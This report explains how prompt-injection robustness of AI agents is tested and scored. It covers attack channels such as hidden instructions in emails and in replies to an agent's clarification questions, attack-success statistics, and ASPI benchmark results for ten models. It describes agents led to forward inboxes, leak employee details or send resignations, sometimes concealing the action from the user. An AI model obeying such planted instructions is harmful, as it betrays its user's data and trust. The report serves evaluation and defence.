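# How frontier developers report prompt-injection robustness for interactive agents

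## Prompt injection, interactive agents and the documents that report on them

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone places text in an AI system's input to make the system follow the attacker's instructions. The term dates from 2022. In a direct injection, the attacker types the text into the chat. In an indirect injection, the attacker puts it in third-party content, such as an email, a web page or a shared document, and an AI system later reads it while working for someone else. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score CVs. One candidate hides an instruction in their CV to approve it for interview, and the model follows it.

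Indirect injection is a particular danger for AI agents. The term "agent" has no settled definition, so this report uses the working one in the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the leading developers' own association: a system that uses outside tools to carry out tasks for a user. Such a system may read a stranger's text while it has access to its user's mailbox. Many agents are also interactive, meaning that they exchange messages with the user during a task, for example to clarify a vague request or seek approval before sending something. Developers publish figures on how often injections succeed against their agents, but those figures are hard to interpret without knowing whether the tests included such exchanges.

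### How an agent works

A language model on its own only produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by wrapping it in software called a harness, which gives it instructions, tools and memory and carries out the actions it requests. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first assembles a prompt from the developer's instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model replies with either a message to the user or a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. If it is a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The cycle repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model replies with a message to the user.

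Bolin calls everything from the user's message to the agent's closing message one turn. The closing message usually reports on the work, but it can also be a question. If the user answers, a new turn begins, and its prompt contains the earlier conversation, including tool outputs.

A task can be long in two senses. It is multi-step if the agent makes several tool calls, and multi-turn if the user, or someone else who answers the agent, sends several messages. An agent can make fifty tool calls without hearing from anyone. Authors do not always distinguish the two terms, so a reader can easily assume that a test labeled "multi-turn" included a conversation when it did not.

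### Why a model obeys text that it should only read

The model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and a stranger's email as one sequence of tokens, the small units of text that it processes. The same network layers handle all of them, and *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) notes that no hard boundary in the architecture separates instructions from data.

Older software had a similar and now largely solved problem called SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never treats the form's contents as a command. David C argues that no such guarantee can be built into language models, because underneath they only predict the next token from the text so far.

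Developers can label each stretch of the prompt with a role (system, developer, user, assistant, tool) and train the model to rank some roles above others. The model should treat a tool result as information, never as an instruction. The labels help less than one would hope. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models judge who is speaking largely by how a passage sounds, even when the label contradicts it.

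Developers acknowledge that they have not solved prompt injection. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), about the agent in its Atlas browser, describes prompt injection as "an open challenge for agent security". The company expects to work on the problem for years and thinks that, like scams on the web, it is unlikely ever to be fully solved. Anthropic, announcing better results for its own browser agent with Claude Opus 4.5, called injection "far from a solved problem". Controls outside the model can protect particular actions more reliably. The Frontier Model Forum describes one design, CaMeL, that turns the user's request into restricted program code and tracks where each piece of data came from, so that an email cannot silently change the plan. But tight limits also make an agent less useful, and the Forum says that deployers have to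 weigh security against usefulness. Where the model itself still decides what to do with untrusted text, a developer can report only how often attacks fail, and the value of that figure depends on the test.

### One task, done in one go and done in conversation

Suppose a user asks an email assistant to summarise this week's emails about the office move and send the summary to Maria. The model calls the mail search tool, and the harness runs the search and adds five emails to the prompt. One is from a stranger posing as a removal firm. It contains a price list followed by an instruction, in white text on a white background, to forward the whole inbox to an outside address. The model may just write the summary and send it to Maria, in which case the injection has failed. Or it may call the forwarding tool, perhaps finishing the summary as well, so that the user notices nothing.

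*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* rightly stresses this difference between the presence of an injection and its success, since a filter that spots suspicious emails does something different from a model that ignores them.

A prompt injection attack involves three parties: a user with a legitimate task, the agent, and an outside source that the agent consults. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) attributes the problem to a mismatch of authority, in which the source directs the agent without having the right to. The damage depends on what the agent can reach. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the dangerous combination is access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with the outside. An email assistant has all three by design. Browser agents vary more. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) compared seven browsers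 with built-in agents and found that some agents could read content embedded from other websites and act on pages, while others could do neither. A result from one surface (kind of product) is therefore weak evidence about another.

Attacks on email agents have worked in practice, including two in which the user made one request and then waited. OpenAI found the first by training a model to search for injections against Atlas. The user asks for an out-of-office reply, and the agent, after reading a planted email, sends the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces the second, an email that outside researchers reported in 2025. It reads like routine office correspondence about a restructuring and says the assistant has full authorisation to pass on an employee's details. It worked half the time in testing.

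Now let the user leave out the recipient: "Summarise this week's emails about the office move and send the summary round." The agent cannot finish without asking. Outside text can affect the run at more points than before:

1. The request. These are normally the user's own words, but people paste things into requests, and a pasted paragraph can carry somebody else's instruction.
2. The search results. The stranger's email arrives here, exactly as it did when the request was complete.
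3. The reply to the agent's question. The agent asks who should get the summary, which is a clarification, and an answer comes back. Sehwag, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *ASPI*, describe three ways for an attacker to get into that answer. The user may look up the recipients in a shared document that the attacker has altered, and copy the attacker's words along with the names. The agent may have asked in a Slack or Teams channel where other people, or other programs, can reply. Or the answer may pass through a web form or other software that an attacker can influence.
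4. The approval. Before sending, the agent shows the user what it is about to do and waits for a yes, which is a confirmation. No new outside text need arrive at this point. But if the model writes the request for approval itself, it does so with the stranger's email already in its prompt, and an extra recipient may look like part of the job.
5. Whatever the user says next. If the user comes back with "now answer the removal firm", the new prompt still holds the old emails. An instruction that the model ignored in the first turn gets another chance in the second.

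An injection in the reply to an agent's question is hard to classify as direct or indirect. Sehwag and colleagues treat it as indirect because the user is honest and the instruction comes from an outsider. But the text may reach the model labelled as the user's, and it answers a question the model asked, so it seems more credible than a search result. For most of the ten models they tested, attacks succeeded more often this way than through ordinary tool results.

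Confirmation requests give the user a chance to stop a bad action. OpenAI designs its browser agent to ask before certain consequential steps, such as making a purchase or sending an email, and advises users to check what information the agent is about to share. ChatGPT also has a mechanism outside the model, Safe Url, which detects when information from the conversation is about to go to a third party. It then either blocks the transfer or shows the user the information and asks whether to send it. Showing the information itself is more reliable than showing the model's summary of it, but it helps only if the user reads it. The Frontier Model Forum warns that people who click through such requests provide only an illusion of oversight.

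Conversations like these are a normal part of agent work, at least in programming. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 500,000 completed turns of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and sorted the agent's reasons for stopping. It stopped to have the user choose between approaches in 35% of cases, to clarify a vague or incomplete request in 13%, and to get approval for an action in 11%. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The exact shares deserve some caution because Claude itself did the sorting and the data end in early 2026. The study also found plenty of work without much conversation, with experienced users letting the agent run without manual approval in over 40% of their sessions. Both ways of working are common enough to need testing.

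### System cards, benchmark papers and safety frameworks

Three kinds of document report how well a given agent resists prompt injection, and they have different authors and purposes.

A system card, which some developers call a model card, is a document that a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. Safeguards here are protections outside the model, such as classifiers that scan incoming content. OpenAI describes its GPT-5.6 card as a detailed account of its work to understand and reduce the model's risks before deployment. A developer knows its own product better than any outsider and can test the model with its safeguards on, but it also chooses which tests to run and which to report.

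Cards change after publication. OpenAI (2026) issued the GPT-6 Astra card in September, corrected some of the card's health results on September 22, and a week later added an appendix on dots, OpenAI's always-on agents built on the same model. The company's *Deployment safety* page, which collects its cards, lists GPT-6.1 Terra as an addendum to the Astra card. A reader looking for an injection result has to check the appendices and addenda as well as the original card.

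Benchmark papers come mostly from researchers at universities and companies who want to compare many models on the same tasks. They usually start from AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces released in 2024. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), AgentDojo has four environments (office work, banking, travel and Slack) and pairs user tasks with attackers' goals in more than 900 combinations. The attack text appears where a stranger's text normally would, in the body of an email or the contents of a file. After each run, a program checks the environment for the result of the attack, such as a money transfer, so no one has to judge the agent's intentions. *ASPI* reuses these environments but removes one necessary detail from each request, like the missing recipient in the office-move example.

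Benchmarks make models comparable, but the agent tested in a simulated bank differs from the product people use and may lack its safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that many agent security problems still lack standard benchmarks or methods of attack testing. Even basic test conditions, such as how many tries the attacker had, may differ between percentages reported in different documents.

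A safety framework is a developer's standing policy on which dangers it tests for and what it does when a model crosses a threshold. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. Most such risk management is voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to write parts of it into law. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, and OpenAI strengthened its protections in response. That threshold covers what the model could do to other people's computers. The Frontier Model Forum treats this as a separate problem from prompt injection, which is about what an outsider can make an honest user's agent do. A framework could be strict about cyber capabilities without requiring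 any test for prompt injection.

### The question for the published tests

In a single-shot tool-use test, the user makes one complete request, and the agent uses its tools until it finishes, with no further message from the user. The question is whether the tests that developers and researchers publish also cover the version of the office-move task where the recipient is missing, or only the version where the user names Maria and waits.

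A small choice in a test's set-up can change how robust an agent appears. *Render Before Reading* (2026) reports an AgentDojo experiment with Claude Haiku 4.5 in which no attack succeeded under the default instructions. The researchers inspected the runs and found that the agent had often put off financial actions because the request was ambiguous. This caution may explain part of the perfect score, whether or not the agent recognised the attacks. For the main experiments, they told the agent that it had enough information to act and should not request clarification. This was reasonable because they wanted to test a defence, and the attacks would otherwise have had little chance of working. It also means that their attack figures for this model come from an agent that had been told not to ask questions.

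## How to read an injection test: the interaction it covers and what its score counts

A published injection result is usually a percentage with a few sentences about the attacks used. To interpret it, a reader needs to know what passed between the agent and its user during the test, and what the percentage is a percentage of. The first five lines of the table below describe the test, and the last two describe the score. If a report omits the information for a line, "not stated" is a better answer than a guess.

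| Line | What to look for | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Who sends the agent messages during the test, and why | Single-shot tool use; several user turns; clarification; confirmation; persistent work across tasks |
| Channel | Where the attacker's text reaches the agent | Tool result; user message; reply to a clarification question; memory or files from an earlier task |
| Attacker | What the attacker knows, and whether the attack changes in response to the agent | Fixed text; text developed on other tasks or models; adaptive attacker |
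| Surface | The kind of product | Browser; coding tool; desktop; connected apps; a simulation of one of these |
| Safeguards | Whether protections outside the model are running | On; off; both reported |
| Unit and attempt budget | What the percentage is a share of, and how many tries the attacker gets | Per run, per attempt or per scenario; number of tries |
| Success rule | What the agent must do for the attack to count, and how questions and unfinished tasks score | A forbidden action; a forbidden action that the user would not notice; a judge's verdict |

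### Filling in the first five lines

The versions of the office-move task cover four of the interactions in the table: a complete request, a second request from the user, a clarification and a confirmation. The fifth is persistent work across tasks, in which the agent saves notes, files or other material and uses it in a later task. An instruction planted on Monday could therefore take effect on Friday. A test that mixes several interactions needs a separate result for each, since an average would hide a weakness in one of them.

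An injection test covers only the interaction that happens live, not the turns written in advance. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models. Every scenario opened with a prewritten conversation of several turns. The attacker's text was in the last segment, for example in an email that the agent had just fetched. The agent then had a single turn, with as many tool calls as it needed. No user answered the agent, and the attacker could not follow up within the run. The competition therefore tested single-shot tool use with a scripted history, even though the transcripts are multi-turn.

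Interaction and channel need separate lines because either can change without the other. Sehwag and colleagues ran each scenario under eight conditions, four with a complete request and four in which the agent had to ask for a missing detail. Each group included one condition with no attack. With a complete request, the attacker's goal appeared in a tool result, the request itself or a follow-up user message. When the agent had to ask, the attacker's goal appeared in an ordinary tool result, the output of the tool used for asking, or the user's reply. The second user message in the follow-up condition is the attack, so this condition does not show what happens when an honest user returns with a new request while an old injection is still in the prompt.

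The attacker line can matter more than any other. Sehwag and colleagues assumed an outsider who does not know the user's task and does not adapt. The competitors in the study by Dziemian and colleagues read the whole conversation beforehand, knew which tool call they had to trigger and could try again after seeing the agent's response. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measured how much tailoring attacks to a model, an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, could raise their success rate. The best existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and its British counterpart then developed new attacks on some of AgentDojo's office tasks and tested them on others they had held back, where the best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three environments, which they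 had not been designed for.

Which surface is most vulnerable depends on the model. Across the competition, attacks succeeded most often against agents using text-based tools (4.8% of attempts), then against agents operating a computer through its screen (3.1%) and least often against coding agents (2.5%). But attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded more often in computer use than with text-based tools. Gemini's rate on computer use was 16.2%, nearly twice its rate on text-based tools.

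Safeguards belong on their own line so that readers do not credit the model with stopping attacks that a filter stopped. Model settings should be noted here too. The competition's organisers turned off extended reasoning in ten of the 13 models to make the comparison fairer to models without it, but customers may well use those models with reasoning on.

### Attempts, turns and steps

An attempt budget of 200 gives the attacker 200 tries at a scenario. Each try normally starts from a fresh copy of the prompt, so the agent remembers nothing from earlier tries. In a 200-turn conversation, whatever the agent has read, asked or agreed to stays in the prompt. An adaptive attacker uses the results of earlier tries to revise the injection, but the agent still sees each version for the first time. The 200 tries can therefore show how the agent holds up against a persistent attacker, but not how it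 holds up over a long conversation.

A "multi-turn" result may also concern jailbreaks rather than injections. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and wants something the model would normally refuse, such as help with a phishing site. A multi-turn jailbreak spreads the effort over several messages, perhaps starting with harmless ones. In a multi-turn injection, the user is the victim, and the hostile text comes from somewhere else. A model might resist jailbreaks better by growing suspicious of its user as the conversation goes on, but that would not protect the victim of an injection, whose instructions the agent should keep following. An outside attacker who exchanges several emails with the agent through the user's mailbox is also carrying out an injection, even though the attacker converses with the agent, because the user is the victim.

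Much of the statistical work on attack success rates concerns jailbreaks. The same arithmetic applies to injections, but jailbreak success rates are not evidence about agents.

The third confusion is between turns and steps. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) reports a multi-step test, although its subtitle mentions "Turn-Budget Sensitivity". In each of its 20 scenarios, the user gives one goal and sends no further messages while the agent calls tools in a loop. The researchers put the injection in the output of the first tool call, the second or a later one to see whether its position matters. An agent that finishes or gives up before the fourth call never reads an injection placed in that call's output, so the run may count as a failed attack even though it didn't test the agent's resistance.

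### Per run, per attempt, per scenario

A scenario combines a user's task, a place for the attacker's text and a goal for the attacker. An attempt is one version of that text, tried on one scenario. A run is one execution of the agent from start to finish. Because a model's output is partly random, testers may run the same attempt several times.

Suppose a tester has 10 scenarios, makes 20 attempts at each and runs every attempt 5 times, for a total of 1,000 runs. The agent does what the attacker wanted in 10 of them, and those 10 runs come from 4 attempts across 2 scenarios. The attack success rate is then 1% per run, 2% per attempt (if one success in five runs is enough) and 20% per scenario.

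The competition's results show the same spread. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0.5% of attempts, yet participants found at least one working attack in 13 of its 37 scenarios, or 35%. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 8.5% of attempts and at least once in all 37 scenarios. Gemini's rate is therefore 17 times Claude's per attempt, but less than three times Claude's per scenario. The rate per attempt is useful for estimating how many of a thousand hostile emails would get through, while the rate per scenario is more relevant to someone facing an attacker with one goal and plenty of time.

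Even "per attempt" can have two meanings. Participants could see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging. They made 271,588 tries and 67,634 submissions, of which 8,648 succeeded. Dziemian and colleagues divide by all tries, which gives a success rate of 3.2% across the competition, while dividing by submissions would give 12.8%.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the name "attack success rate" misleads, because in jailbreak studies it usually means the share of goals the attacker reached, not the share of attacks that worked. They also found the label "Top-1" used for two different calculations. If five attack templates each break a different 10 of 100 scenarios, one calculation gives 10%, the score of the best single template. The other gives 50%, because it counts a scenario as broken if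 any template breaks it.

### What repeated attempts do to the score

Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds, and assume that it is the same for every attempt, whatever happened before. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p. Independent probabilities multiply, so k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is what remains:

1 − (1 − p)^k

A small chance of success per attempt grows quickly over repeated attempts. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, calculate that a 1% chance per attempt becomes about 60% over 90 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues calculate that the same 1% becomes 98% over 392 attempts. They chose 392 because an earlier study had given its own jailbreak method 392 responses per request and a rival method one. That study concluded from scores of 89% and 31% that its own method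 was more effective.

The formula applies when one success is enough. *The Great Pretender* (2026) also considers the stricter rule that an attack counts only if it works every time, which gives p^k. For an attack that works half the time, ten tries produce a score of 99.9% under the first rule and 0.1% under the second. The stricter score measures how reliable an attack is, but it is a poor guide to the danger from an attacker who needs to succeed only once.

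Real attempts are not independent in the way the formula requires, partly because scenarios differ. Suppose attacks succeed 10% of the time on average against each of two agents. The first agent has a 10% chance of failing on each attempt in every scenario, so ten attempts per scenario break about 65% of scenarios. The second always fails in one scenario out of ten and never in the rest, so ten attempts still break only 10%. CAISI's result was between these extremes. When its staff tried attacks with five different goals 25 times each, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%, whereas the formula predicts practically 100%. The competition result was also lower than predicted. Participants made roughly 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 and broke 35% of the scenarios, compared with the formula's prediction of about 80%. This comparison is rough because the prediction assumes that they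 spread their attempts evenly across scenarios, which they did not.

In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) account for this variation by letting the success probability differ between requests, following a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The share of requests still unbroken after N attempts then shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−α), where α depends on how many requests are very hard to break. With α at 0.5, four times as many attempts halve the unbroken share, say from 20% to 10%. The simple formula would take it from 20% to 0.16%. Using 100 attempts per request, their method predicted jailbreak rates at 1,000 attempts with an average error of less than two percentage points. They also found an attack that did worse than its rival on the first attempt but better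 by the fifteenth, so even a ranking may depend on the number of attempts allowed.

Adaptive attackers break the assumption in the other direction, because their later attempts draw on earlier ones. *IterInject* (2026) describes a program that rewrites an injection using feedback on how it did. In 992 cases across four models, the program succeeded 635 times, and 616 of those successes came after the starting version. In the competition, one family of 63 nearly identical attacks, which told the agent that it was inside a simulation, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Once somebody has found such a template, later attempts are much more likely to succeed.

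Differences between scenarios make the simple formula too pessimistic about the agent, while an attacker who learns makes it too optimistic. Readers seldom know which effect is larger, so they need more data to convert a rate for one attempt into a rate for 100, or the reverse.

### When no attack succeeds

An agent that scores zero may still be vulnerable. If the true attack success rate is p, the probability of seeing no successful attacks in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n. The conventional 95% upper bound is the p at which this probability is 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and since ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p, the bound is about 3/n. Zero successes in 30 runs are therefore compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%, and zero in 300 with up to about 1%.

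Drug-safety researchers use this "rule of three" for side effects that no patient in a trial has had. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule also works for subgroups, so readers of system cards can apply it to each surface. If no attack succeeds in 300 runs spread equally over ten surfaces, the bound is 1% overall but 10% for each surface. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how many patients the researchers studied, for how long, and how thoroughly they looked for harm. In an injection test, thoroughness depends on the strength of the attacks. The bound covers only attacks like those in the test, and CAISI's jump from 11% to 81% shows that a result with old attacks may reveal little about new ones.

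Other formulas give slightly different bounds. For zero successes in 40 runs, the rule of three gives 7.5%, while *DefenseComposer* (2026), a paper on combining several defences, gives 8.8%. The difference is mostly because a two-sided 95% interval leaves 2.5% above its upper end instead of 5%. The usual textbook error bar is much worse, because it makes a score of zero look perfectly certain. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a yes-or-no score as the square root of s(1 − s)/n, where s is the observed rate. This equals zero when s is zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against such error bars for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points.

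All of this assumes that the n runs are independent. Miller, who works at Anthropic, found that when a test asks several questions about the same passage, accounting for this grouping could triple the standard error. If the answers within a group always agree, each group amounts to a single observation. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for such calculations, applies the same reasoning to repeated samples of one item. Suppose an injection test has zero successes in 300 runs, with 10 runs for each of 30 scenarios. The bound is 1% if the runs of a scenario are independent, but 10% if they always agree, because there are then only 30 trials. The results can't show which case applies, because 300 identical outcomes contain no information about whether runs of the same scenario tend to agree.

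AgentDojo pairs the same user tasks with many attackers' goals, so the pairs are not fully independent. In an extreme case, an agent ignores a planted email and then answers nine more messages in the same conversation with that email still in its prompt. The tester has observed one conversation, not ten independent trials. Miller recommends publishing the number of groups next to the number of questions, and readers of an injection result need the same two numbers.

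### What counts as a success

Testers also have to decide what the agent must do for an attack to count. In the study of injection depth, the attacker's target, such as an address, had to appear in an actual tool call, and mentioning it in a reply was not enough. The competition was stricter in most scenarios, where the agent had to take the harmful action and also conceal it in its final response, as judged by a language model. Counting the harmful action alone, attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded about 16% of the time, almost twice the published rate of 8.5%. *Will the User Ever Know?* (2026) reports a separate rate for such hidden successes, and found that concealment depends on whether the agent returns to the user's task after doing what the attacker wanted. Its tests were single-turn, and it acknowledges that a user might notice the attack later in a longer conversation.

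A judge that reads text can distort the score badly. Nguyen and colleagues scored jailbreaks that translate a request into a little-used language. The success rate was 96.0% with a judge that only checked for refusal phrases, but 2.7% with a language model given detailed instructions. Many responses contained no refusal because the model had only translated the request back into English.

Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected score as the judge's detection rate times α plus its false-alarm rate times 1 − α, where α is the true success rate. When α is low, the second term dominates. If 1% of attacks succeed, and the judge catches all of them but also raises a false alarm on 2% of the others, the expected score is about 3%, and most of it is error. Repeated attempts increase the error. If each scenario gets 100 attempts and the judge raises false alarms independently on 1% of them,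 it would wrongly mark about 63% of unbroken scenarios as broken. A program that checks the outcome, as in AgentDojo, avoids most of these errors.

The remaining choices concern runs that end in a question or an unfinished task. Suppose an agent works on the office-move task 100 times with the stranger's email in the mailbox:

| Outcome | Runs |
|---|---|
| Sends the summary and ignores the attack | 50 |
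| Sends the summary and forwards the inbox | 10 |
| Forwards the inbox and never sends the summary | 10 |
| Does neither | 10 |
| Stops to ask the user a question, and the test ends there | 20 |

If a run that ends in a question counts as safe, the attack success rate is 20 out of 100, or 20%. If the tester leaves those runs out, it is 20 out of 80, or 25%. If the tester instead answers the questions and lets the agent continue, and it forwards the inbox in 10 of those 20 runs, the rate rises to 30%. Counting a question as safe scores the interaction before it has finished, so the agent gets credit for asking without being tested on what it does with the answer. This may partly explain Claude Haiku 4.5's perfect score under AgentDojo's default instructions. Leaving runs out can make models harder to compare. Sehwag and colleagues had to drop runs in which the agent failed to ask even after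 a reminder, since there was no reply to attack. Each model therefore faced a somewhat different set of scenarios, so they repeated the analysis on the scenarios in which all ten models had asked.

Unfinished tasks can lower the rate. If the tester counts only attacks that leave the user's task intact, and so are harder to notice, the rate in the example falls to 10%. An agent that does nothing would score a perfect 0%, so AgentDojo and *ASPI* report separately how often the agent completes the user's task. In the example, the agent resisted the attack or stopped in 80 of 100 runs but did the job safely in only 50.

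### Reading an invented card entry

Suppose a developer publishes this: "The model is highly robust to indirect prompt injection. In multi-turn agentic tasks covering email and web browsing, an adaptive attacker made 100 attempts at each of 50 scenarios. Attack success was 0.2%, and 0% with safeguards enabled."

| Line | Answer for this entry |
|---|---|
| Interaction | Not stated. "Multi-turn" could refer to user messages or to rounds of tool use |
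| Channel | Third-party content, presumably emails and web pages that the agent fetches. Whether any attack arrived in a reply to the agent: not stated |
| Attacker | Adaptive. Knowledge of the user's task and the agent's tools: not stated |
| Surface | Email and browser. Actual product or simulation: not stated |
| Safeguards | Both reported |
| Unit and attempt budget | 100 attempts per scenario. Unit not stated, but it can only be attempts or runs |
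| Success rule | Not stated, including the treatment of questions and unfinished tasks |

The 0.2% must be a share of attempts, because 0.2% of 50 scenarios would be a tenth of a scenario. Assuming one run per attempt, the attacker succeeded in 10 of 5,000 attempts. The attacker broke 2% of the scenarios if all ten successes fell in one scenario, and 20% if each fell in a different one.

For the result with safeguards, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.06% per attempt if the 5,000 attempts are independent. An adaptive attacker's attempts are not independent, so it is safer to treat the 50 scenarios as the trials. By that count, the same attacker with the same budget might still break up to about 6% of similar scenarios.

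## How clarification questions and longer conversations change attack success

A card that doesn't describe the interaction may omit the fact that most affects its score. The clearest evidence comes from the May 2026 benchmark by Sehwag and colleagues, a team led from Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers. They ran the same tasks and attacks with and without a clarification question.

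### Removing one detail from the request

The benchmark has 728 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal, drawn from AgentDojo's simulated workplaces: 407 in the office environment, 130 in banking, 97 in Slack and 94 in travel. A language model edited each task to remove one detail that the agent could not look up, most often a date, a time or a recipient. For example, it changed "When is my next Yoga Class?" to "When is my next Class?" It removed an average of 3.6 words per task.

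The agent could ask for the missing detail through a tool called ask_user, and GPT-4o-mini answered as the user. Human raters judged 99% of 200 sampled answers correct.

When an agent asked its question, the testers saved the run and continued it from there in four ways. One continuation had no attack, and the other three each placed the attack somewhere different: in a later tool result, in the ask_user reply, or in an ordinary user message.

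The four continuations are identical up to the question, so any differences between them must come from what followed it or from randomness in the model.

The main comparison is between an attack placed in a tool result when the request is complete and an attack placed in the ask_user reply. *ASPI Benchmark*, Scale AI's documentation for the code, specifies the same attack text for both. The text is a stock AgentDojo wrapper that presents the attacker's goal as important instructions.

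### Results for ten models

The first four columns of figures below are percentages. The last two are differences in percentage points, calculated only on tasks where the model asked a clarification question.

| Model | Asked a question | Complete request, attack in tool result | After a question, attack in tool result | After a question, attack in reply | State effect | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
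| Claude Opus 4.7 | 63.6 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 2.2 | −0.4 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.7 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 4.9 | +0.2 | +4.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 12.0 | 0.0 | +12.0 |
| o3 | 55.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 34.0 | −1.2 | +31.3 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 77.5 | 1.1 | 3.7 | 24.3 | +2.3 | +22.9 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 74.9 | 2.2 | 7.4 | 35.7 | +5.0 | +33.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 55.2 | 41.9 | 36.8 | 63.2 | −7.8 | +18.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.8 | 18.7 | 14.5 | 42.2 | −2.5 | +25.2 |
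| DeepSeek V3.2 | 72.7 | 65.4 | 50.9 | 77.3 | −16.1 | +10.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 54.0 | 11.1 | 12.2 | 63.1 | −4.6 | +46.3 |

Nine of the ten models were more vulnerable to attacks in the reply than to attacks on tasks with complete requests. Attack success rose from 1.8% to 34.0% for o3, from 2.2% to 35.7% for Gemini-3-Flash and from 11.1% to 63.1% for Kimi K2.5. No attacks succeeded against GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 when requests were complete, but attacks in the reply succeeded 12.0% and 4.9% of the time. Attack success against Claude Opus 4.7 stayed near 2% in both conditions, and all its failures were in travel tasks.

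The ranking hardly changes on the 68 tasks where all ten models asked a clarification question (a rank correlation of 0.988). The kind of work makes a bigger difference. Attacks in the reply succeeded against Gemini-3-Flash in 65.7% of Slack tasks and 21.9% of banking tasks. More than half of the scenarios involve office work, so the overall figures lean towards it.

Models that read the transcripts found that attacks often worked even when the agent had asked for exactly the missing detail, so bad questions do not explain the failures. Several agents most often completed both the user's task and the attacker's. In Scale's announcement of the results, *When AI Agents Ask, Attackers Can Answer*, Siegel (2026) stresses that such a run would pass any test that checked only whether the agent had completed the user's task.

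OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released stronger models since May, and o3 was already old when the paper appeared, so the percentages come from superseded models. They still show that a model can score well on complete requests but less well on incomplete ones.

### Separating the question from the channel

Two things change between the main conditions. The agent has asked a question, and the attack has moved from a tool result to the reply. Sehwag and colleagues separate the two by using the condition in between, where the agent asks, gets a clean answer and then meets the attack in a tool result:

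total change = (tool result after a question − tool result with a complete request) + (reply − tool result after a question)

The first bracket is the state effect, and the second is the channel effect. For Gemini-3-Flash, the state effect is 5.0 points and the channel effect is 28.3, for a total of 33.3 points. For DeepSeek V3.2, having asked a question lowers attack success by 16.1 points, but moving the attack into the reply raises it by 26.3, for a net rise of 10.2 points.

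Calculating both effects on the same tasks avoids a misleading comparison. On the tasks where Kimi K2.5 asked for clarification, asking lowered the success rate of attacks in tool results by 4.6 points. Comparing its rates of 11.1% and 12.2% would make asking seem to increase its vulnerability slightly, because the first rate covers all 728 tasks and the second covers only those where it asked, which were riskier to begin with.

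The channel effect is large and positive for most models. The state effect is clearly positive for the two Gemini models, clearly negative for DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen3-235B and Kimi K2.5, and too small to distinguish from zero for the other five. Sehwag and colleagues suggest that ambiguity makes some models more receptive to instructions, while others become more cautious after asking a clarifying question, but their experiment does not test either explanation.

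Part of the pattern may come from the models' different starting rates. A model that starts near 0% can't fall much, and the four models with the highest starting rates had the four largest falls. An agent that gets stuck after the reply may also never open the poisoned email. DeepSeek V3.2 finished 80.1% of complete requests without an attack but only 59.1% of tasks after a question. Lower completion can't fully explain the pattern, though, because Gemini-3-Flash's completion rate fell even further, from 92.6% to 55.2%, while its vulnerability to attacks in tool results rose.

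Differences in exposure could also inflate the channel effect, because an agent that asks a question is bound to read the reply but may finish without reading a particular tool result.

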